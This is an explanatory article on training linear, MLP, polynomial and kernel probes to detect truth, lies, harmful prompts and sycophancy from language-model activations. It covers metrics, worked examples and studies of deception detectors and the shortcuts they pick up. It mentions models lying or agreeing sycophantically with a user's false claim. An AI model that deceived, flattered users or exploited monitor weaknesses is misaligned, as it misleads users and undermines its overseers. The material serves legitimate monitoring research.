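# Linear and Nonlinear Probes for Truth, Deception, Harmfulness and Sycophancy in Language Models

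## Activations, probes and the four concepts

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Training changes only the probe. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes while studying image-recognition networks. AI safety researchers now train them to detect false statements, lies, harmful requests and sycophancy, the tendency to defer to a user at the expense of accuracy.

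The most common kind of probe is linear, meaning that its score is a weighted sum of the model's activations plus a constant. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can separate two groups of texts with a curved boundary, whereas a linear probe can only use a flat one, but this flexibility does not necessarily improve detection. When two probes perform differently, the cause may be the shape of the boundary, but it may also be differences in the labels, the way each probe combines information across a text, the training procedure or the test data.

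### From text to activations

A tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model maps each token to a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and turns the output into probabilities for the next token.

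Most current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between token positions. If "baseball" appears earlier in a passage, attention can remove the animal features from the vector for "bat". In chat models, a token's vector can draw only on earlier tokens. The second part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a hidden layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. An MLP probe is the same type of network, but it is not part of the model, and a researcher trains it afterwards.

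Both parts add their output to the vector they received and do not replace it. If h is the vector that enters a layer at one token, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

h′ = h + Attention(h and the vectors of earlier tokens)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and adds to it. At any depth it equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Its width runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

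An activation is the vector at one layer for one token, so a 50-token text produces 1,600 residual-stream activations in a 32-layer model. A probe usually uses the activations from only one layer.

### Training a probe

The researcher starts with texts labelled 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. In lie detection, each text is typically a transcript of a query and the model's reply, and the label records whether the reply is a lie, as in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). The researcher runs each text through the model, saves the activations at a chosen layer, fits a classifier to them, and tests it on texts not used for fitting. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses 80% of its examples for training and 20% for testing. Because a text has many tokens but needs one score, the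 researcher also needs a rule for combining them, such as taking the last token or averaging over all of them.

Logistic regression is the usual way to fit a linear probe. For an activation x with d entries it computes

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where p is the estimated probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the cross-entropy loss small. For one text with label y this loss is

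−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

and the procedure averages it over the training set. A text with label 1 costs 0.105 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 if the probe gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes dominate. The points where s = 0 form the flat boundary between the two predicted classes.

The difference of means needs no optimisation. It takes the average activation of each class and subtracts:

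θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new activation x is its projection onto θ, θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d·x_d. Earlier work had added θ to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) turned it into a classifier, which they call a mass-mean probe.

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions from the same data. Suppose an activation has only two entries. Truth adds 2 to the first entry, while formal wording raises both entries equally and is as common in true statements as in false ones. The difference of means is then (2, 0). With these weights, a true, informal statement at (2, 0) scores 4, but a false, very formal one at (3, 3) scores 6. Given enough such data, logistic regression learns weights roughly proportional to (1, −1). Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the effect of formality, so the true statement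 scores 2 and the false one scores 0.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the difference of means a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and the linear probe's direction a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. Under some conditions, multiplying the pattern by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activations vary together, converts it into the filter. Marks and Tegmark proved that with unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, the result coincides with the direction found by logistic regression.

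"Linear probe" can refer to more than one baseline. A study that compares an MLP probe only with an uncorrected difference of means may find a performance gap that logistic regression would have closed.

### Measuring how well a probe does

Suppose a test set has four lies and five honest replies. Probe A scores the lies 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the honest replies 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

With a threshold of 0.5, probe A flags three lies and one honest reply. Recall, the share of lies it catches, is 3/4. The false-positive rate, the share of honest replies it flags, is 1/5. Precision, the share of flagged replies that are lies, is 3/4. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), here 0.75. If the threshold drops to 0.25, the probe catches all four lies but flags two honest replies. F1 rises to 0.80 while the false-positive rate doubles to 2/5, so an F1 score is hard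 to interpret without knowing the threshold.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random lie scores above a random honest reply. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a lie and an honest reply, and probe A orders 17 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.85. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means the probe separates the classes but ranks them in reverse. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC because logistic regression scores centre on zero and raw difference-of-means scores do not, so no single threshold suits both of their methods.

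Two probes with the same AUROC can also perform differently in use. Suppose probe B ranks one lie first, then an honest reply, then the other three lies, then the other four honest replies. It also gets 17 of 20 pairs right, so its AUROC is 0.85 too. If no false positives are acceptable, probe A catches two lies and probe B only one. If one honest reply in five may be flagged, probe A catches three and probe B all four. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures this difference. Work on deception commonly uses a rate of 1%, which would still mean 10,000 false alarms in a million honest replies. Some studies report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed. For probe A at a threshold of 0.5, it is 0.775.

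### Truth, lies, harmful requests and sycophancy

In one of Bajwa and Poesio's training examples, a user claims to be a geography professor, says that Bishkek is in Germany, and asks the model which country it believes the city is in. Suppose the model agrees with the user.

Most work on truth probes labels a statement true or false regardless of who makes it or why. Marks and Tegmark limit the label to plain factual statements and exclude several things that people also call truth, including dishonest expressions of opinion and compliance with instructions. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model says that Paris is in Egypt, the model has complied, but the statement is still false.

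Whether the reply is a lie depends on what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true. It defines inaccuracy as holding a false belief. A model that sincerely places Bishkek in Germany is inaccurate but not lying. Because the definition of lying does not refer to the facts, the same model would be lying if it said "Kyrgyzstan" in order to mislead, even though the statement is true.

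Ren and colleagues determine what a model believes by asking it the same question several times, without any pressure to lie, and checking that the answers agree. Without this check, the labels can be wrong, as Cooney, Africa and Irving point out in *Did you lie?* (2026). A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex, and it isn't lying in either case.

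Papers differ on what counts as deception, so two datasets labelled "deceptive" can contain quite different behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, concentrate on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice may not qualify, because it may only be responding to the name. They consider role-play ambiguous. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settle the role-play question by convention. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, even when the model is playing a conspiracy theorist.

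Harmfulness is a property of what the user wrote. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) train on prompts labeled harmful or harmless, and the label doesn't depend on whether the model later refuses or complies. The professor's question about Bishkek is harmless. A request for help with a poisoning may be harmful even if it contains no false statements.

Sycophancy depends on how the reply relates to the user's text. Agreeing with the professor is sycophantic because the professor is wrong. If the user had never mentioned Germany, the same reply would be a plain error or a lie. Agreeing with a user who is right does not count as sycophancy in Bajwa and Poesio's data. Such replies make up 29% of their negative examples, which include them because a probe that detects only agreement will misclassify them.

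### A probe learns whatever separates the labelled texts

The fitting procedure uses only vectors labeled 0 or 1, so the probe can learn any difference between the two groups that lowers the loss, even one unrelated to truth or deception.

One such difference is the probability of the text. Marks and Tegmark calculated that in their statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. A probe trained only on these statements could succeed by detecting probability instead of truth. Inserting "not" changes the correlation to −0.63, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it now makes the statement false. If the training data includes both versions, probability no longer predicts the label well.

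It is harder to tell what a probe detects when the label comes from an instruction. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, both members of a pair contain the same unfinished factual statement. Only the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) differs, describing the assistant as honest or as deceptive. The probe is applied only to the statement's tokens, since the prompt would reveal the label. But attention has already carried information from the prompt into the activations at those tokens, and because the words are identical, only that information can distinguish the two members. It might be something like an intention to deceive, or equally a trace of the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues note that the system prompt also predicts the label in several earlier training sets. To address this at test time, they place true and false answers under the same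 prompt.

Exposing the problem requires test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the concept, because ordinary held-out texts share the shortcut with the training texts. The danger also grows with the flexibility of the probe, because an MLP probe can use every accidental difference that a linear probe can use, as well as nonlinear ones.

### Why the comparison matters

The linear representation hypothesis is that language models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space (*Beyond the Black Box*, 2026). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction, where an activation lying far along it represents something very furry. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that this is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

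For people who build monitors, the choice between linear and nonlinear probes depends mostly on compute and reliability. A linear probe needs only about one multiplication and one addition per activation entry, so it can run on every request. Oldfield and colleagues argue that robust monitors need more powerful probes, because evidence is growing that some features lack a simple linear structure. If that is true of the concept a monitor targets, a linear probe will miss cases that a better classifier would catch. Otherwise, the larger probe just adds parameters to train and more ways to fit accidents of the training data.

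Researchers who study how models store concepts want to treat the same comparison as evidence about the model, which is a more demanding use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that probing reveals what a classifier can decode from an activation, and that the model may not use this information. A monitor can work well with information the model does not use, as long as that information keeps tracking the behaviour, but an account of how the model represents truth or deception needs more evidence than successful decoding.

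## What a nonlinear probe can read that a linear probe cannot

Suppose a model stores two facts about a conversation in two entries of an activation vector, x₁ and x₂. x₁ is 1 if the user's claim is true and −1 if it is false. x₂ is 1 if the reply agrees with the claim and −1 if it disagrees. A researcher wants a probe that detects correct replies. A reply is correct if it agrees with a true claim or disagrees with a false one, so the label is 1 when x₁ and x₂ are equal and 0 when they differ.

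| User's claim | Reply | x₁ | x₂ | Label | x₁ + x₂ | Size of x₁ + x₂ | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | agrees | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| false | disagrees | −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| true | disagrees | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| false | agrees | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A linear probe can read either entry, but it cannot detect whether their signs match. This is a version of the exclusive-or problem, except that exclusive-or is true when the two inputs differ. With the score s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct replies score b + (w₁ + w₂) and b − (w₁ + w₂), while the incorrect ones score b + (w₁ − w₂) and b − (w₁ − w₂). Both classes centre on b. The class with the wider spread has one member above both members of the other class and one below both. Of the four pairs of one correct and one incorrect reply, the probe therefore ranks two in the right order. If the spreads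 are equal, counting each tie as half also gives two out of four, so the AUROC is 0.5 for any weights.

A linear probe can reach 75% accuracy. The score x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive only when the reply agrees with a true claim, which classifies three of the four cases correctly. No linear probe gets all four right, because any linear score has the same average in both classes. The usual fitting methods don't find the 75% solution. Both class means are (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and logistic regression sets both weights to zero and gives every reply a probability of 0.5.

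Sycophancy is easier to read from the same two entries. A sycophantic reply agrees with a false claim, which happens in only one row of the table. A linear probe can pick out that row, because the score x₂ − x₁ − 1 is positive there and negative in the other three. So whether a linear probe is enough depends on the label as well as on what the model has stored.

A nonlinear probe can detect correct replies by computing either the size of x₁ + x₂ or the product x₁x₂, shown in the last two columns of the table. In this example the model stored only two separate facts and the probe combined them, so the probe's success would not show that the model had worked out whether the reply was correct.

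### Hidden units

An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes

s = b + a₁·ReLU(u₁·x + c₁) + … + a_m·ReLU(u_m·x + c_m)

where ReLU(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. Each u_j is a list of d weights, u_j·x is the corresponding weighted sum of the activation's entries, and m is the number of hidden units. Training adjusts all of the a, u, b and c values. Without the ReLU, the formula would reduce to a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant, and the probe would be linear again.

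Two hidden units are enough for the conversation example:

s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1

At most one unit is above zero for any reply, and the units' outputs add up to the absolute value of x₁ + x₂. The score is 1 for correct replies and −1 for incorrect ones. The boundary is two parallel lines with the incorrect replies between them. An MLP probe of this kind has a boundary made of flat pieces, which can follow a curve more closely when there are more hidden units.

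### Products of entries

A probe can also multiply entries directly. A full quadratic probe adds a weight for every pair of entries:

s = b + w·x + (the sum of W_ij·x_i·x_j over all i and j)

In the example, the quadratic probe needs only the product x₁x₂. But for an activation with 4,096 entries, the table of pair weights W has about 16.8 million numbers, and a table for triples would have about 69 billion.

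A low-rank bilinear probe reduces the number of weights by restricting W. Oldfield and colleagues use one as a baseline, with the form xᵀAᵀAx, where A has R rows a₁, …, a_R. This equals the sum of R squared projections, (a₁·x)² + … + (a_R·x)². A single row (1, 1) solves the conversation example, because (x₁ + x₂)² is 4 for correct replies and 0 for incorrect ones. But squaring removes the sign, so x and −x always get the same score. On its own, this form cannot learn a concept if activations point one way for positive texts and the opposite way for negative ones, which is the simplest case for a linear probe.

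The truncated polynomial classifier that Oldfield and colleagues propose keeps the linear part and adds higher powers. Cut off at degree n, its score is

s_n = b + w·x + (the sum of λ_kr·(u_kr·x)^k over k = 2, …, n and r = 1, …, R)

Each added term projects the activation onto a learned direction u_kr, raises the result to the power k, and multiplies it by a learned coefficient λ_kr, which may be negative. The product in the example takes two quadratic terms:

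x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The formula resembles that of the MLP probe, with powers in place of the ReLU. With R = 64, the value in the main experiments, each degree needs 64 × 4,097 = 262,208 weights for a 4,096-entry activation. This saves weights but limits the quadratic part to 64 directions.

Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial one degree at a time. They first fit a linear probe, then hold its weights fixed and train only the quadratic terms to minimize the cross-entropy loss of the two parts added together. They repeat this for each higher degree, up to degree 5, always keeping the earlier terms fixed. When they trained all the terms at once, the versions cut off at a lower degree did not work reliably.

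In this procedure, the classifier at n = 1 is exactly the linear probe, and the linear weights never change afterwards, so any difference between s₁ and s₂ comes from the quadratic terms. On Oldfield and colleagues' main test of harmful prompts, the full polynomial gained at most about 1.4 F1 points. We can also calculate exactly how much each pair of entries adds to the score. For a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb, the degree-2 classifier gave Gemma 3 27B's activation a score of 18.11, but the pairs that Oldfield and colleagues single out for raising it added only 0.005 each. These contributions are hard for a person to interpret when the evidence is spread over so many pairs.

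### Similarity to labelled examples

A kernel probe compares a new activation x with the training activations x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴺ⁾:

s = b + α₁·κ(x⁽¹⁾, x) + … + α_N·κ(x⁽ᴺ⁾, x)

The kernel κ measures similarity, and the learned coefficient α_i is positive for examples with label 1 and negative for those with label 0. In a support vector machine, many of the coefficients are zero. With the linear kernel x·x′ the result is a linear probe. The polynomial kernel (x·x′ + c)^p adds products of up to p entries without listing them. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is

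κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the activations and σ sets how quickly similarity fades.

We can use the four conversations as training examples, with coefficients of 1 for correct replies and −1 for incorrect ones, b = 0 and σ = 1. The point (1, 1) has similarity 1 to itself, e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.02 to the other correct reply and e⁻² ≈ 0.14 to each incorrect one, so its score is 1 + e⁻⁴ − 2e⁻² ≈ 0.75. The other correct reply also scores 0.75, and both incorrect ones score −0.75.

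Researchers used kernels in probes for grammar before the current work on safety. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) builds on a linear probe that predicts how many steps separate two words in a sentence's dependency tree, a diagram linking each word to the one it depends on. The linear probe transforms the two words' activations with a matrix and measures the distance between the results. White and colleagues replaced this distance with one derived from a kernel, which left the number of learned weights unchanged. They tested the probes on multilingual BERT, an earlier transformer, in six languages.

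The RBF probe recovered more of the links between words than the linear probe in all six languages, with gains from 2.6 percentage points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. The polynomial kernel helped only in English and Tamil, and the sigmoid kernel did worse than the linear probe in every language. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, later simplified the design and again found the RBF probe more effective than the linear one on BERT.

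White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly, and they note that the RBF kernel resembles the formula for attention. But their results also suggest that some of the RBF probe's gain may come from a better match with the task's scoring rule. The probe's squared distance can never exceed 2, so it separates close words well and distant words poorly, and recovering direct links depends mostly on close words. On a second measure, the correlation between predicted and true distances, the RBF probe did worse than the linear one in English, Finnish and Korean.

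### When length determines the class

A class can also depend on an activation's length. Suppose the negative examples are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the positive ones around a circle of radius 3, both centred on the origin. If x is in a class, so is −x. A linear probe that ranks one positive–negative pair correctly therefore ranks the pair with both signs flipped wrongly, so the AUROC is again exactly 0.5. The best linear boundary just touches the inner circle. It classifies all the negative examples correctly but only 39% of the positive ones, for an accuracy of about 70%.

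The quadratic score x₁² + x₂² − 4 separates the circles perfectly. An MLP probe with four hidden units also separates them perfectly by adding the absolute values of x₁ and x₂, because that sum is at most 1.42 on the inner circle and at least 3 on the outer one.

The linear probe fails here only because the points lie in all directions. If the activations of both classes pointed the same way and differed only in length, the weighted sum along that direction would be larger for the longer ones, and a linear probe would work. Rescaling every activation to length 1 before training would remove the difference between the circles, and then a nonlinear probe would fail too.

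### What networks have been found to store

The conversation example assumes that the model has not computed whether the signs match. If another entry of the activation already held x₁x₂, a linear probe could read it. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed in 2024 that directions for the exclusive-or of two features are common in language models. They may be a by-product of the model representing feature A slightly differently when feature B is present, as suggested in the discussion under his post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a small but systematic difference is enough for a linear probe to read the exclusive-or.

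In a partial replication on a different model, a participant in the same discussion read each of the two features with over 90% accuracy, but their exclusive-or with at most 75%. A linear probe can reach 75% from the two features alone, as in the conversation example, so this result does not show that the model stored the combination.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) gives stronger evidence of storage along more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and do the same with the months. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day is two days from Monday. In the activation for "Monday", they moved the point on the circle to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers,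 this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions off the circle in Mistral, the angle determined which day the model treated as the input.

Engels and colleagues call the circle linear because it lies in a flat two-dimensional plane, and nonlinear because no single direction captures it. They still found it with a linear probe, which had two outputs, one for each coordinate. A straight line in the plane can also separate any one day from the other six, or the weekend from the working week. It cannot separate "Monday or Thursday" from the rest, because the other days lie on both sides of the line joining those two. Other parts of the activation might still make that label linearly decodable.

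A model may also represent months in a circle without using that circle for calendar arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, which arranges months in a circle at the token that names the month. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. When they copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14 (or, oddly, 114), and never a month. The addition uses circular features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. These findings are compatible with the experiments of Engels and colleagues if the month circle only identifies the input.

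The weekday circle is a real, though small, counterpart to the length example. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave models sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. As the wording became more balanced, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle while staying close to the direction of one of the two days. At an even split, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than for a sentence that committed to one day. Within the plane of the circle, sentences that commit to one day therefore form an outer ring and uncertain ones form an inner ring, and no linear probe could separate the two rings across all seven days. A linear probe on the full activation might still succeed, since words like "usually" could leave traces outside that plane.

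Gupta and colleagues also tested Engels and colleagues' suggestion that positions between two days represent the time of day. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving the activation halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours, which suggests that time of day has its own direction.

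### A sequence that generic probes cannot read

The clearest case of storage without separate directions comes from much smaller networks of a different type. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. These networks read tokens one at a time and keep everything they remember in a single vector.

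The smallest networks, with vectors of 48 or 64 numbers, used one direction for each symbol wherever it occurred and recorded its position by scale. In a simplified version that Csordás and colleagues built, each token has 0.4 times the weight of the one before. For the sequence A, B, C the stored vector is

h = A + 0.4·B + 0.16·C

where A, B and C are the vectors for the three symbols. The network outputs the symbol that dominates the sum, subtracts it, and then finds the next one. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. To test the account, they replaced a symbol at a chosen position by adding the difference between two symbol vectors at the matching scale. In networks of size 64 this worked 87% of the time. Replacing a linear subspace for each position almost never worked at that size, though it worked every time in networks of size 1,024.

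They also trained probes to recover the sequence from the stored vector:

| Size of vector | Linear probe | MLP probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The onion probe repeats the peeling procedure, while the linear and MLP probes predict the whole sequence at once. At size 64, the linear and MLP probes perform almost equally, even though nearly the whole sequence is recoverable. The MLP probe has a large advantage over the linear probe only at size 128, and by size 1,024 all three probes work.

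Layered storage suits sequences that the network retrieves in order, and it depends on the network receiving its previous output at each step. When Csordás and colleagues removed that feedback, a linear probe reached 89% at size 64. They suggest that large language models might also face pressure to compress, because they store many features in a limited residual stream, but they did not test transformers.

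Later work has found mixed evidence that transformers encode information in the length of their vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, that could have encoded a token's position in the length of their output vectors. Length and position were only weakly correlated (at most 0.31 in absolute value), and the heads instead encoded position as a smooth curve along two fixed axes. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), however, proposes as a working hypothesis that length carries some information about sentence structure in transformers with LayerNorm, one version of the rescaling step. This may not hold for RMSNorm, the version used in the Llama and Mistral models.

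### Why a more flexible probe can still do worse

An MLP probe can imitate any linear probe with two hidden units, since

ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x) = w·x

A truncated polynomial classifier can reproduce any linear probe by setting λ, the coefficients on its higher-order terms, to zero. An RBF kernel probe can approximate a linear probe as closely as desired within any bounded region. A bilinear form without a linear part cannot do this, because it gives x and −x the same score.

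The best MLP probe therefore has a loss at least as low as the best linear probe's. With unlimited training data from the same source as the test texts, and training that always finds the best weights, the MLP probe's test loss could not be higher than the linear probe's. Its AUROC or F1 can still be slightly lower, because training minimises the loss rather than optimising those metrics directly. If an MLP probe does clearly worse on the test data, the cause must be too little training data, training that stopped at poor weights, or a difference between the training and test data.

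The amount of training data matters more for an MLP probe than for a linear probe because the MLP probe has many more parameters and can overfit far more easily. For a 4,096-entry activation, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, while an MLP probe with 64 hidden units has 262,273.

Training is also less dependable for nonlinear probes. A linear probe trained with logistic regression has a convex loss, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The loss of an MLP probe can have many local minima, and the random starting weights affect where training ends. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found high variance between probes that differed only in their starting weights, particularly nonlinear ones, so they trained many and kept those that did best on validation data. A study that trains each type of probe only once may therefore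 report a gap that different starting weights would have reversed.

The conversation example shows how a change in the data after training can hurt the more flexible probe. Suppose a researcher wants to detect agreement, but every user claim in the training set is true. Then x₁ is always 1, so x₂ and x₁x₂ are identical, and an MLP probe may learn either one. If it learns the product, it will give the wrong answer whenever a later claim is false. A linear probe that has only these two entries cannot learn the product.

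In a real model, a linear probe may pick up the wrong feature too. Marks argued that if the activation already contains an exclusive-or direction, a linear probe is as likely to pick it up as the intended feature. *Compressed Computation* gives a reason this may happen less often than he feared. In its toy network, reading the exclusive-or takes weights as large as 40/3, compared with 4 for the plain feature, so the usual penalty on large weights favours the plain feature.

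## Linear and MLP probes for the truth of statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained one of the first truth probes, an MLP with three hidden layers that uses a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. Later that year, Marks and Tegmark argued that a linear direction was enough. They took the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, and this direction separated the two about as well as probes fitted by optimisation. Moving activations along it also changed whether the model treated a statement as true. The two studies used different statements and tests, so comparing them does not show how much an MLP improves on a linear probe trained on the same activations.

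Most direct comparisons of linear and MLP probes date from 2025 and 2026. Some studies label whether an answer supplied by the researcher is true, while others label whether the model's own answer is correct. Both kinds of study may call the false or incorrect answers "hallucinations", a term for fluent text that the facts or a given source do not support.

### Negation and the second direction

A probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" can fail on statements such as "Paris is not in Egypt", and the way it fails looks like an argument for nonlinear probes. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, gave a linear explanation. They describe the activation at the end of a statement approximately as

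a = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which works the same way for both kinds of statement. The vector t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction, along which truth points one way in affirmative statements and the opposite way in negated ones.

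Suppose μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). The four kinds of statement then have these activations:

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score, trained on affirmative statements | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Egypt | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Egypt | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

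With only the affirmative statements, the difference of means is (2, 4), which ranks the negated statements in reverse because t_P is longer than t_G. With all four statements, the two contributions of t_P cancel, the difference of means is (2, 0), and the same linear probe classifies all four correctly.

The second entry of each activation depends on the product of truth and polarity, so on its own it has the form of the exclusive-or problem. A linear probe would fail if the model stored only that product and the polarity, but Bürger and colleagues found that the model also represents a general truth direction, which a linear probe can use. Their classifier scores an activation on the truth direction and on a polarity direction, then fits logistic regression to the two scores. Its decision therefore still depends on a weighted sum of the activation's entries.

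An MLP probe trained only on affirmative statements would not solve the problem either, because both entries predict the label in those statements. This is consistent with Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), who found that early truth probes, including MLP probes, failed on negated statements.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested the explanation more widely. They trained logistic regression, linear support vector machine, difference-of-means and MLP probes on the last-token activations of the statements that Bürger and colleagues had assembled. Each statement was labelled by whether it is factually true. They chose the layer where the mean activations of true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. This choice didn't depend on any probe's score, but it favours layers where a linear probe should work.

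Bao and colleagues then trained each probe on affirmative statements from one of six topics and tested it on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes failed on all six topics on Llama-2-7B, while all four types succeeded on all six on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The differences between the four types were negligible from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards. Bao and colleagues conclude that in more capable models, performance depends more on the model than on the probe. They also report that the direction learned from affirmative statements moves closer to the general direction as models become more capable, which would mean t_P shrinks relative to t_G in the formula above.

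A flexible probe might also construct a distinction that the model never learned. To check for this, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the probes on its activations for statements about classes of animals. The AUROC was 0.50 for logistic regression and the support vector machine, 0.52 for the MLP probe and 0.58 for the difference of means. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0. When they applied probes trained on simple statements to trivia and exam questions, the linear support vector machine did best overall.

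### True and false answers that the researcher supplies

Linear and MLP probes match most closely in Aiersilan (2026), *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with each weight compressed to four bits. Each model processed a prompt followed by a true or false answer from a benchmark, and the probes read the activation at the answer's last token. Although the title refers to hallucination, the labels mark whether the supplied answer is true, so the model need not hallucinate.

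The MLP probe had two hidden layers, of 256 and 64 units. To limit overfitting, Aiersilan used dropout, which switched off a random fifth of the units at each training step. Aiersilan trained both probes with the same small penalty on large weights, and trained each three times from different random seeds. Across the 12 combinations of four datasets and three models, the MLP probe had the higher AUROC in five, tied in five and had the lower AUROC in two. Its largest gain was 0.010, while the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 0.025.

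In half of these comparisons, the MLP probe had almost no room to improve on the linear probe, which already scored at least 0.997. These comparisons used HaluEval, whose false answers come from a language model, and a synthetic set of simple facts about capitals, chemical symbols, books and planets. The more informative comparisons used TruthfulQA, which pairs correct answers with false ones that resemble common human mistakes, and FEVER, which consists of claims checked against Wikipedia. On these two datasets, the linear probe scored between 0.904 and 0.960, and the MLP probe scored 0.003 higher on average.

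The MLP probe was more accurate on the synthetic set, classifying 97.5% to 99.2% of the statements correctly, against 91.3% to 96.3% for the linear probe. But on two of the three models the linear probe's AUROC rounded to 1.00, so a threshold other than the fixed 0.5 would have separated true from false statements almost perfectly. Changing the constant b would correct this and keep the boundary linear.

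Aiersilan also trained both probes at every layer, and their performance curves across layers look almost identical. If these models first stored truth in a form that only a nonlinear probe could read and made it linear later, the MLP probe should have succeeded at earlier layers than the linear one.

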